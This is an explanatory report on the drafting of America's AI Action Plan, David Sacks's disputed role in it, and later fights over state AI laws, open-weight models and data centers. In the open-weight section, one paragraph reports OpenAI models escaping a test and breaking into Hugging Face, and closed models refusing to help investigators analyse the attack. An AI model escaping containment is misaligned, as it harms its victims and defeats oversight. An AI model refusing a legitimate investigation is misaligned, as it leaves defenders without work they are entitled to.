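# David Sacks and the drafting of America's AI Action Plan of July 2025

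## Who wrote the AI Action Plan, and what was David Sacks's part?

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan carries the names of three officials: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, the special adviser for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, in his capacity as national security adviser. President Trump did not sign the plan, which is not binding, but he signed three executive orders the same day. Executive orders are written instructions from the president that federal agencies must follow within existing law.

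Trump assigned the plan jointly to Sacks and two other officials, and Sacks signed the result and promoted it in public. Dean Ball, a policy adviser on Kratsios's staff, describes writing it. Press reports often treat the plan as Sacks's work, which goes further than the record supports. How much of the substance he steered is harder to establish.

### The order that commissioned the plan

The plan filled a gap that Trump created on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when he revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Biden had signed the order in October 2023. It set out general principles, provided for developers to share information about the safety of their models with the government, told agencies to study AI's risks and added protections for workers and consumers, according to the Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive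 Order*. Many accounts, including one of Ball's, make the small mistake of attributing the repeal to the order that commissioned the Action Plan. The White House told Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025) that the repeal came through Order 14148, which cancelled a batch of Biden's orders.

Trump signed the order commissioning the plan, number 14179, on 23 January. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), declared it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three officials 180 days to submit a plan for doing so. It named them by office, as the science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. They had to coordinate with the president's economic and domestic policy advisers, the budget director and the heads of relevant agencies.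 The plan was due on 22 July and came out a day late.

Sacks had slightly less power than the other two. Under the order, the science adviser and the national security adviser decide which agencies are relevant to the plan, without Sacks's office. All three had to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, but the science adviser and the agency heads handled any exemptions from the old rules needed in the meantime. Trump gave no reason for the difference. It may be because Sacks was a temporary adviser with no department.

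### The officials and their staff

Sacks came to government from venture capital, where he ran the investment firm Craft Ventures. Nover's *Meet David Sacks, the new White House AI czar* notes that he had been chief operating officer of PayPal. He is one of the four regular hosts of *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors. In 2024 he held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home, and he has said he never expected to enter government until Trump came on the podcast, Goldman (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*. Trump announced his appointment on 5 December 2024. In a post quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2024), Trump wrote that Sacks would "guide policy" on AI and cryptocurrency and lead the president's council of science advisers. "Czar" is the usual nickname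 for such a role. Legally, Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary federal adviser who may keep private business interests and serve up to 130 days in a year.

Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The office has a small budget that Congress sets, and it cannot order other agencies to do anything. Ball estimated that it had 25 or 30 staff when he left, compared with the 150 he had heard it had under Biden.

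Mike Waltz was national security adviser when Trump signed the order and held the post until May 2025, by which time most of the plan's text existed. Rubio, the secretary of state, then took on the job as well.

Two staff advisers are relevant here, Sriram Krishnan and Dean W. Ball. Krishnan, a former investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was a senior policy adviser at the White House. Ball had spent ten years at think tanks before he started an AI newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*, in January 2024. Soon after the 2024 election, he published a piece on what the next administration should do about AI. People about to join the administration contacted him, and Kratsios, whom the Senate had not yet confirmed, asked whether he would join too. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, Ball said that getting the offer was easier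 than arranging the job. OSTP has so little money that other institutions formally employ many of its staff, and his own hiring took months to arrange. He started in April 2025 and stayed for four months.

### How OSTP drafted the text

Most of what the public knows about the drafting comes from Ball, who gave two long interviews soon after leaving. In the fuller one, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he said OSTP received the lead role on "day two or three" of the administration, well before he arrived.

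The first public step was a request for comments. Mintz's *AI.gov Inadvertent Disclosure Reveals President's Plan* (2025), a law firm's briefing, put the number received in March at over 8,000. Ball and his interviewers later spoke of about 10,000. Ball read many of them and found that most of the useful material came from a small share. Some commenters gave him specific, usable proposals on electricity for data centers, a subject he was still learning. Other comments came from groups he would never have thought to ask, such as dairy farmers' representatives. He wanted a section on agriculture but dropped it because he did not have enough recommendations he was sure of. He also met hundreds of people from outside government, perhaps more than a thousand by his own estimate.

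Ball joined in April and estimated that by the end of that month the draft was about 75% the same as the published plan. It may have come together so quickly partly because OSTP had begun without him, though he did not describe what he found on arrival. He did say that he brought ideas with him, having done most of his research for the plan before he took the job. He came to think the White House was a poor place to develop new policy because nobody there has time to think, and he advised anyone taking a policy post to arrive with ideas already worked out.

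Clearance, the process of getting agencies to agree to the text, took the next two and a half months. In the usual interagency process, the White House calls together every agency with a stake in a policy, and they work on shared drafts. With his superiors' approval, Ball instead sent each agency only the objectives that concerned it. Each objective had a paragraph of explanation and a few recommended actions. If an agency appeared in one recommendation out of five, it got all five, so that it could see what the others were doing. The Commerce Department, which appears throughout the plan, saw nearly everything. Ball compared the result to 20 or perhaps 40 small interagency processes running side by side. The White House offices received the complete text about a month in advance. The agencies received it only at the very end and had to approve only their own passages.

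He limited who saw the draft partly to reduce the risk of leaks, since officials often leak a proposal to kill it. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that he did not want every person in the federal government commenting on every part of the strategy, and thought "a lot of cool ideas" might have died that way. Before some of his exchanges with agencies, he used AI models to simulate their objections so that he had answers ready. Many of the conversations were less about wording than about persuading an agency's leaders to support a proposal, and he often held those in person.

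The drawback of this method was that no agency outside the White House could assess the whole plan until it was nearly too late to change it. Ball could work this way because the plan contained only recommendations. The three executive orders, which do bind agencies, went through the ordinary process. In his launch-day post on Hyperdimensional, *America's AI Action Plan*, Ball wrote that the plan would have been far weaker without the agencies' comments.

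In late May Rubio reorganised the National Security Council, the White House staff that normally dominates policy on technology and security. The change had nothing to do with the plan, but it gave the plan's drafters more influence. Much of the work that the council had shared with OSTP passed to OSTP, and anything "vaguely AI-related" passed to Ball. OSTP now counted for more inside the White House, but Ball also saw that, without the council's backing, it had a harder time against a cabinet secretary who disagreed.

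### The competing accounts of authorship

Accounts published by the evening of the plan's release differed on who produced it. In *Fortune*, Goldman credited Sacks and Krishnan with producing it over the previous six months. Steakin (2025) credited Sacks and OSTP in ABC News's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*. Ball's post that day named Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio as the authors, as did *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Mintz had already called Sacks the "lead architect" in June, before anyone outside government had seen the text.

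Ball gave a different account after he had left. He told Statecraft that OSTP "held the pen", and that he personally held it for the great majority of the process. In Washington, whoever holds the pen keeps the master copy and decides between agencies' changes when they are incompatible. Later in the same interview he said, "I wrote the plan". He was more modest when he spoke to The Cognitive Revolution, saying that he was not the single author but had exercised a good deal of creative and stylistic direction.

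Some of the disagreement is only about the word "author". Senior officials who sign a government strategy count as its authors whether or not they drafted any of it, and Ball followed that convention while he was on the staff. Goldman's version is hard to reconcile with Ball's. It appeared without a stated source in a report from an event that Sacks was hosting, and it gives OSTP no role in the drafting. Ball has an obvious interest in his own story, since he had just gone back to writing for a living. But he told it twice and at length, with dates and procedures that dozens of former colleagues could have contradicted. His account is much better evidence of who wrote the text.

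It is weaker evidence on who decided the wording. Ball spoke to Statecraft about Kratsios, Rubio and the agencies, but did not bring up Sacks. Perhaps Sacks had little to do with the text, or Ball was being discreet, or nobody asked. Ball did say that he cleared his process with people "higher on the totem pole", but he did not name them.

### What Sacks demonstrably did

Sacks's role is partly documented. Trump's order assigned the plan jointly to him and two others, and he signed the plan. In a statement for the release, covered in Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, he said that Trump had "directed us to produce this Action Plan". The word "us" is consistent with the joint assignment. Blaze Media reported that he and Kratsios briefed reporters on a press call.

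He had also given a preview six weeks earlier, on 10 June 2025, in conversation with an Amazon Web Services vice president at the company's conference in Washington. He said Trump's directive from the first week was that the United States "has to win the AI race". In the remarks that Mintz quotes, he put China only three to six months behind and argued that since private companies do the innovating in America, government should be "an enabler of the private sector". He distinguished constructive regulation from the kind that "hobbles our companies". He also defended selling American technology abroad and complained that the Biden administration's rule on chip exports had "made diffusion a bad word".

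Much of this also appears in the plan, which is some evidence that Sacks supplied its outlook. He told the June audience that winning depended on three pillars, which GovCIO Media's *White House AI Czar Outlines Industry's Role in Global AI Race* lists as innovation, infrastructure and a sustainable AI ecosystem. The first two are also the plan's first two pillars. The third has a different name in the plan, though the opening paragraph says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards. If Ball was right that White House offices got the full text only about a month before publication, Sacks knew its structure sooner than most of them. But by 10 June the draft had been at least three-quarters finished for about six weeks, so he may have been describing a document that others had shaped.

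A looser argument for Sacks's role rests on his associations. *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) traced the administration's AI agenda to the podcasts of Silicon Valley billionaires, and Sacks hosted one of the best known. That is a fair account of where the agenda's general outlook came from, but it does not show who wrote any given recommendation. Ball had also published his own ideas on AI policy before he or Sacks worked in the White House.

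Critics have sometimes gone further and attributed the plan's words to Sacks himself. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group hostile to him, lists the plan as one of his major contributions and presents its line about not letting bureaucracy "smother" AI as his own warning. The only visible basis for that is his signature, but Kratsios and Rubio signed the plan too. The plan's emphasis also differs from his in places. In June he voiced concern about chip controls driven by fear, while the plan has one heading on enforcing export controls more strictly and another on closing loopholes in them. The two positions don't contradict each other, because he had been attacking a Biden rule that the administration was dropping anyway, but a plan written to his taste alone would probably have had a different balance.

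Neither Goldman's article nor Ball's interview with Statecraft includes testimony from someone who saw Sacks add, remove or rewrite a passage. Such testimony would settle how far he directed the plan's contents. Until it appears, that question remains open, and it is safest to call Sacks one of the three officials responsible for the plan and a prominent public advocate for it.

### The launch

The launch on 23 July did much to link Sacks's name with the plan. It was a live podcast called "Winning the AI Race", hosted by *All-In* and the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. It took place in Washington's Andrew Mellon Auditorium, where Franklin Roosevelt had announced conscription in 1940 and the founding members of NATO signed their treaty in 1949. Goldman described patriotic music, videos of giant data centers and factories, and plush white chairs in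 front of American flags.

Sacks sat on stage as a host, with his fellow podcasters and three founders of the forum. One founder, Jacob Helberg, was then Trump's nominee for a senior economic post at the State Department. The guests included Kratsios, whose office had drafted the plan; Vice President JD Vance, who received a standing ovation from several hundred people; and the heads of the two big American designers of AI chips, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD. Su called the plan "an excellent blueprint". Vance warned against regulating "ourselves to death". David Friedberg, one of Sacks's co-hosts, told the audience that AI was not destroying jobs.

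Sacks opened by saying that the United States had to win the race with China and that the consequences of losing it were "unthinkable". He then went through the three pillars. Trump also spoke, comparing the contest to the space race. In a thread three days later, Sacks (2025) likened Trump's speech to John F. Kennedy's declaration of the space race. In August, Kratsios told ministers from the Asia-Pacific region that Sacks had called it the most significant speech on technology since Kennedy's on going to the Moon, and that history would probably prove Sacks right (Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*).

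Ball valued the event for its effect inside the government. By his count, five cabinet secretaries joined the president and vice president in announcing the plan. Agencies tend to act on what their leaders have praised publicly, and during his last weeks at OSTP he noticed many more officials asking for the office's view.

### Sacks since March 2026

Sacks left the adviser's post in March 2026. He first indicated that he was leaving in a television interview with Bloomberg, and an administration official then confirmed it to Mitchell (2026), who reported it in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. The stated reason was the 130-day limit on special government employees. Sacks had spread out his 130 days, so they lasted from January 2025 into a second year.

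Sacks moved to a new role as co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Trump had promised him the leadership of that council in December 2024. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named the first members on 25 March, including Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

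Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), published in June, called Sacks and Krishnan "key architects" of the administration's AI agenda, which is broader than the Action Plan, and reported that Krishnan would leave by the end of that month. Sacks had stepped back from daily work. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked with both men on overriding state AI laws, was continuing their work inside the White House.

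Sacks kept his access to Trump after losing the office. In September 2026 the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him the "top Trump adviser on AI", and Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, described a powerful outside adviser with a direct line to the president. Basu's main example is from May 2026, when Mythos, a highly capable model from the AI company Anthropic, alarmed the White House enough that officials considered reviewing the most advanced models for 90 days before release. Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was a very long time in AI and could let China catch up, and Trump weakened the proposal. Because Sacks and the companies made the same case at the same time, his own part in the result is about as hard to isolate as his part in the plan.

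## What does the plan change for AI regulation and open models?

The Action Plan does not change any rules by itself. In the introduction, the White House calls its contents "policy recommendations that this Administration can deliver", meaning actions agencies can take with their existing powers and budgets. The plan has 30 objectives, half of them under the innovation pillar. Each has a paragraph or two of reasoning and a list of recommended actions, often with a lead agency. An agency can ignore a recommendation without breaking the law, and a state or company cannot challenge one in court until an agency acts on it.

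The plan's effect therefore depends on what officials did next. Within five months, Trump went well beyond the plan on state AI laws. The plan made modest proposals for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A year later, officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

### The five actions on regulation

The plan lists five actions under "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", none with a deadline. One is for OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and to raise the answers with the relevant agencies. OSTP published that request in September 2025. Because OSTP cannot make another agency drop a rule, it can use the answers mainly to argue for changes.

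The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, has the broader job of working with every agency to find and revise or repeal whatever "unnecessarily" hinders AI, including regulations, memoranda, guidance documents and agreements between agencies. The breadth matters because an agency can withdraw a memorandum quickly, whereas repealing a regulation usually requires public notice and comment.

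Two of the plan's actions concern state AI laws. OMB is to have agencies consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary AI funding. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone networks and broadcasting, is to evaluate whether state AI laws interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934.

The remaining action is a review of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. The review covers every investigation the FTC opened under Biden, to make sure none relies on a legal theory that "unduly" burdens AI innovation. It also covers all the FTC's final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and the government should try to modify or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation.

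The FTC has cancelled at least one order. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to deceive, because the tool could turn a few words into a detailed product review with invented specifics. Rytr accepted an order barring it from offering the feature. Two Republican commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump later made chairman. In December 2025 the commission reopened the case and set the order aside, citing the Action Plan. So one recommendation changed a company's legal obligations, though Ferguson might have dropped the order anyway, given his dissent.

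### State AI laws

Three weeks before the plan came out, Congress rejected a much stronger measure, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The House had passed it in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, helped lead the effort to remove it, arguing that the moratorium would strip protections from children and artists.

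The plan says that federal AI money should not go to states whose "burdensome" rules would waste it, but that the government should respect "states' rights to pass prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". It does not define "burdensome" or "prudent". The action it recommends is narrower than this general statement, since it would limit funding only if a state's rules may make that particular funding less effective. If a state restricted AI in hospitals, for example, an agency could reasonably doubt the value of paying for hospital AI there, but it would not have that reason to withhold a grant for weather forecasting.

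Trump went further at the launch on the same day, calling for a single federal standard in place of 50 state ones. In the autumn, his allies in turn tried Congress again but failed to get a ban on state AI laws into the annual defense bill. By then, a draft executive order had leaked and part of Trump's base had turned on Sacks. The order would have given Sacks "immense influence" over AI policy, according to Briefly's *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*.

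Trump signed the final version, Order 14365, on 11 December 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drops the clause about prudent laws and singles out Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination" for criticism. It set several things in motion:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states.
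- The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some of the remaining money in a federal broadband program.
- Agencies had to work out whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on a state passing no conflicting AI law, or on a binding promise not to enforce one while the grant lasts.
- The FCC had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override state standards.
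- The FTC had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make developers alter a model's "truthful outputs".
- Sacks and Kratsios had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt, or override, conflicting state AI laws.

The order went further than the plan on grants. Under the plan, an agency would consider whether a state's law made the agency's own grant less useful, whereas the order let it use an unrelated grant to get the law dropped. The order has exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and a state's own use of AI, but they apply only to the draft law for Congress, not to the task force or the funding conditions.

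Sacks's role is much easier to establish in this order than in the Action Plan. The order gives his office a part in all six of these steps, and he is the only White House adviser the agencies must consult on the three that concern grants, the FCC and the FTC. Kratsios has a part in three of the six, although his role was slightly stronger than Sacks's in the order that commissioned the plan.

Some Republicans objected on principle. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, pointed out that an executive order cannot override state legislation, though Congress could. A federal statute can displace state law, as can a rule that an agency makes under powers Congress gave it, but a president's instructions to his own staff cannot. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made the same case against each of the administration's moves (Broadband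 Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026. On 20 March the White House sent Congress its legislative framework, which asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The FTC missed its March deadline. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement, under which federal law would override an act like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

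The order has come closest to success in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added pressure, but Colorado's legislators had already postponed the act in 2025, before the order existed, so they may well have rewritten it without being sued.

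The main effort in Congress is now bipartisan and has moved steadily away from what Trump asked for. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to the Roll Call headline *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still regulate the businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. In November Trahan proposed giving states more room through "floor preemption", which would preserve any state law stricter than the federal one. That would protect many of the laws the December order was meant to remove.

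By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no statute preempting state AI laws, and no court had ruled in favor of the administration's legal theories. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, though they think a federal standard is possible.

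### "Ideological bias" and Order 14319

The plan also calls for three actions on free speech and "American values". The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, is to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its voluntary guide to AI risk. CAISI, the department's AI testing center, is to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The government is to buy large language models only from companies that keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

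Trump made the last of these binding on the day of the launch with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires answers to factual questions to be truthful, put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" requires that answers not be slanted towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Under this principle, developers also may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

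The order binds agencies and affects developers only through their federal contracts. A company that sells nothing to the government can ignore it. Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. But a vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. Those losses could be large enough to influence how a company trains a model it also sells to other customers.

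OMB published its guidance for agencies in December 2025, about three weeks late. It relies heavily on documents that large developers already produce, such as usage policies and summaries of how they built and tested a model. It also calls for vendors to give users a way to report outputs that break the principles.

The main objection is that nobody can define neutrality. Answering a question means choosing which facts to mention and whose terms to use, and on a contested subject each choice will look partisan to somebody. The order, for example, treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as ideological concepts that developers should not build in, yet whether and how much these things affect people's lives is partly an empirical question. A developer who trained a model to avoid them could fail the truth-seeking principle while trying to satisfy the neutrality one.

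Defenders can reply that the order does not need a full definition. It prohibits only deliberate slanting, and Trump told OMB to let vendors comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's instructions or similar documents, without handing over its weights. Some of his examples are easy to judge. A model that changes the race of the Founding Fathers in a historical picture has made a factual error, whatever one thinks about diversity. A rule without a full definition can work for errors like that, but it leaves the hard cases to agency heads, who serve the president and could read "neutral" as "agreeable to the administration".

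### Open-weight models

The plan is friendlier to open-weight models than many people in the AI safety debate would be. The White House wants more of them for three practical reasons: startups can adapt them without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments can use them on sensitive data they cannot send to an outside company, and academics need access to a model's weights for rigorous experiments. Its strategic reason is that open models could become world standards, so it wants the leading ones to be American and "founded on American values".

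The plan leaves the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". The government's role is to create a supportive environment, and three of the five recommended actions would make computing power easier to get. Two of those three concern the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The plan recommends bringing in more help from technology companies and building a permanent organisation to run the program. The remaining two actions are a new national research plan and meetings to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

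The plan's most original idea is a financial market for computing power. Buyers who need a lot of it often have to sign a long contract with a giant cloud provider, and few universities or startups can afford one. Buyers of oil or wheat can pay today's price for immediate delivery on a spot market, or fix a price now for later delivery on a forward market. With similar markets for computing, a university could buy a month of capacity when it needed it, and a provider could sell time that would otherwise go to waste. But such markets work best when units are much alike, and an hour on an old chip is worth far less than an hour on a new one. Cheaper access would also help developers of closed models as much as developers of open ones.

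None of the five actions pays anyone to train a leading open model, so it is not very surprising that the plan's main goal has not been met. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese labs as "now the global default for open-weight AI". Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese, and lists models from four Chinese developers.

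Earlier in the year, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, told Ball on his podcast, Interconnects AI, that his own work was "totally falling behind the frontier". Ball agreed that the short term looked bleak and thought that even the Chinese open models had lost ground to the best American models. The gap between open and closed models later narrowed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put open models about four months behind closed ones by September, at a lower price. Open models as a group have done well since the plan came out, but the leading ones are not the American models that the White House had in mind.

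### The July 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights later that month. The model beat the leading American systems on some tests, and the people behind the Action Plan were divided in their reactions.

Sacks responded the next day by blaming American regulation. He wrote that the country was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centers and a push for federal approval of new models, while China would not "play by our rules". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) presents his comments partly as an answer to Anthropic, which had recently proposed giving the government the power to block unsafe releases.

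Ball, who had joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, posted an assessment that day. He thought K3 was about as good at coding as the best public models from the start of the year, and did not think copying from American models could explain its performance. But he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from investing in the next generation, and predicted that a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as a public utility. He guessed that the administration would make Chinese models legally risky to use rather than formally ban them. Still, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes him as saying he "might be fine" with open release of models at K3's level of risk.

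Sacks asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture, in which companies get the government to write rules that protect them from competitors. OpenAI would be an obvious beneficiary. Ball said he had been making a prediction and did not think the policy was a good idea. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Ball the industry's "supreme village idiot", according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*.

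Ball's prediction was well informed. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) reports that officials were already considering trade restrictions, liability for companies that host Chinese models, and new supply-chain rules. One source said that enough legal doubt would make a ban unnecessary. On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of building K3 through large-scale distillation, that is, by training it on answers from an Anthropic model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the government's list of foreign parties that American firms need a license to supply.

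Stout (2026) replies to Ball's economic argument in detail in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. He points out that Linux, a free operating system, did not end investment in software, and that companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it. He argues that customers who still want the best model will pay for it, and that if a free model is good enough for them, the expensive one was not worth its price. This is persuasive about customers but less so about timing, because a lab has to recover the cost of training a model before a free equivalent appears, and a lead of four months leaves little time to do it.

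Stout's argument about the law is stronger. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict what Americans can sell to it but would not stop anyone in the United States from downloading its models. A ban on the files themselves under the president's emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for "informational materials". Courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of Trump's 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

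An incident earlier in July also showed why an American company might want a Chinese model. OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards interfered because the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on its own computers, which kept its data in-house, and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Uren (2026), who describes the incident in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, opposes a ban, but he also warns that people can easily remove the safeguards from open models and expects those models to be capable of similar attacks before long.

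Much of the industry took Sacks's side. Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, accepted that more capable models should be released with more care. In *Openness Made All of This Possible*, it urged the government to consider the drawbacks of restrictions before imposing them. Sacks said on *All-In* that treating Chinese open models as stolen goods would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, since American companies build on them. He gave the examples of Thinking Machines and the coding company Cursor, which he said had both started from an earlier Kimi model (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't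 Want Competition*).

This puts Sacks closer than Ball to the text Ball drafted, at least on open models. Kratsios's complaint is also compatible with that text, because he objected to how Moonshot had allegedly obtained its model's abilities, and the plan's support for a developer's right to release a model does not cover theft. The administration had not carried out Bessent's threat by October, when *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that it had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Zhou expected narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, alongside technical defenses by American labs and support for American open models.

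## What do the plan and its executive orders do about data centers and AI exports?

The rest of the plan is mostly about building data centers in the United States and selling American AI abroad. Trump signed an executive order on each when the plan was launched. By November 2026, the Commerce Department had chosen 33 packages of American technology to promote to foreign buyers under the export order, but there was still no good evidence that the plan had sped up any permits or added power to the grid. On chips for China, the administration has tightened some controls and loosened others.

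### The case for building faster

The White House based the Action Plan's infrastructure pillar on a comparison with China, writing that American energy capacity had "stagnated since the 1970s" while China was rapidly building out its grid. The date is misleading, because American power stations generated about twice as much electricity in 2005 as in 1975. Output then stayed roughly flat for some 15 years. Still, that later stagnation matters to a company trying to connect a data center now, because utilities had got used to planning for very little growth.

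The White House also said that environmental permits and other rules made it "almost impossible" to build at the necessary speed. Labor is another constraint. A week after the launch, Kratsios spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He said that the head of a company working on Stargate, a huge data center project in Texas, could not find enough electricians and was flying them in from more than 40 states (CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025)). To address the labor shortage, the plan recommends more apprenticeships and training in the building trades.

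### Permits and Order 14318

The plan's main target is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major decision, such as leasing land or granting a permit, before making it. An agency can skip the full study if the decision falls under a "categorical exclusion", a type of action that normally does no significant harm. The plan recommends new exclusions for data centers and recommends that agencies adopt each other's exclusions where they can.

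The plan also recommends wider use of FAST-41, a process that Congress created in a 2015 transport law. A project in FAST-41 must still pass the same federal reviews, but it gets a public timetable for them and a council that presses agencies to keep to it. Developers also need a Clean Water Act permit to fill in a wetland or stream. The plan calls for agencies to explore a nationwide permit, which would approve a whole category of such work in advance. It would cover sites big enough for a modern data center and would not require developers to notify the government before construction.

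Trump turned most of this into instructions with Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). A project qualifies for help if it meets any one of four conditions:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical demand, roughly what 80,000 American homes use.
- It protects national security.
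- The secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

The order covers only data centers that need more than 100 megawatts for AI, so every data center it covers automatically meets its condition on electricity demand. The other conditions matter mainly for projects that supply data centers, such as chip factories, transmission lines and power plants. For example, a cabinet secretary could designate a small turbine factory but not a small data center. The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment among the things it covers, but not wind or solar equipment.

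Agencies had ten days to list their existing exclusions from environmental review, and the White House's Council on Environmental Quality had to coordinate new ones. The Environmental Protection Agency had to help speed up permits by changing its rules under the main air, water and chemical laws. It also had 180 days to write guidance on reusing polluted industrial sites. The Army had 180 days to decide whether data centers and their suppliers needed their own nationwide water permit. Agencies also had to assess how common construction work over the next ten years would affect endangered species, all at once instead of project by project.

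Commerce also had to start an initiative to support these projects financially, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. The order provides no new money for this, but it makes federal aid easier to accept. If the aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies must presume that the government does not control the project, so the aid alone does not require a NEPA study.

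### The argument over federal land

Trump's Order 14318 revoked Order 14141, which Biden had signed on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. Ball told Statecraft that Biden's order was 30 pages long and "all about federal land". Ball wanted to "turn down the volume" on using federal land, but the Action Plan and Trump's order still offer federal sites, including land on military bases.

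Ball did not think land was the main obstacle to construction. He also disliked the politics, because he thought people who saw data centers on public land as a public sacrifice would resent making it for "distant billionaires in California". And he was wary of the government as a landlord. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, had wanted to give companies land in exchange for commitments such as better cybersecurity. Ball saw some merit in that, but warned that a government can write whatever it likes into a lease.

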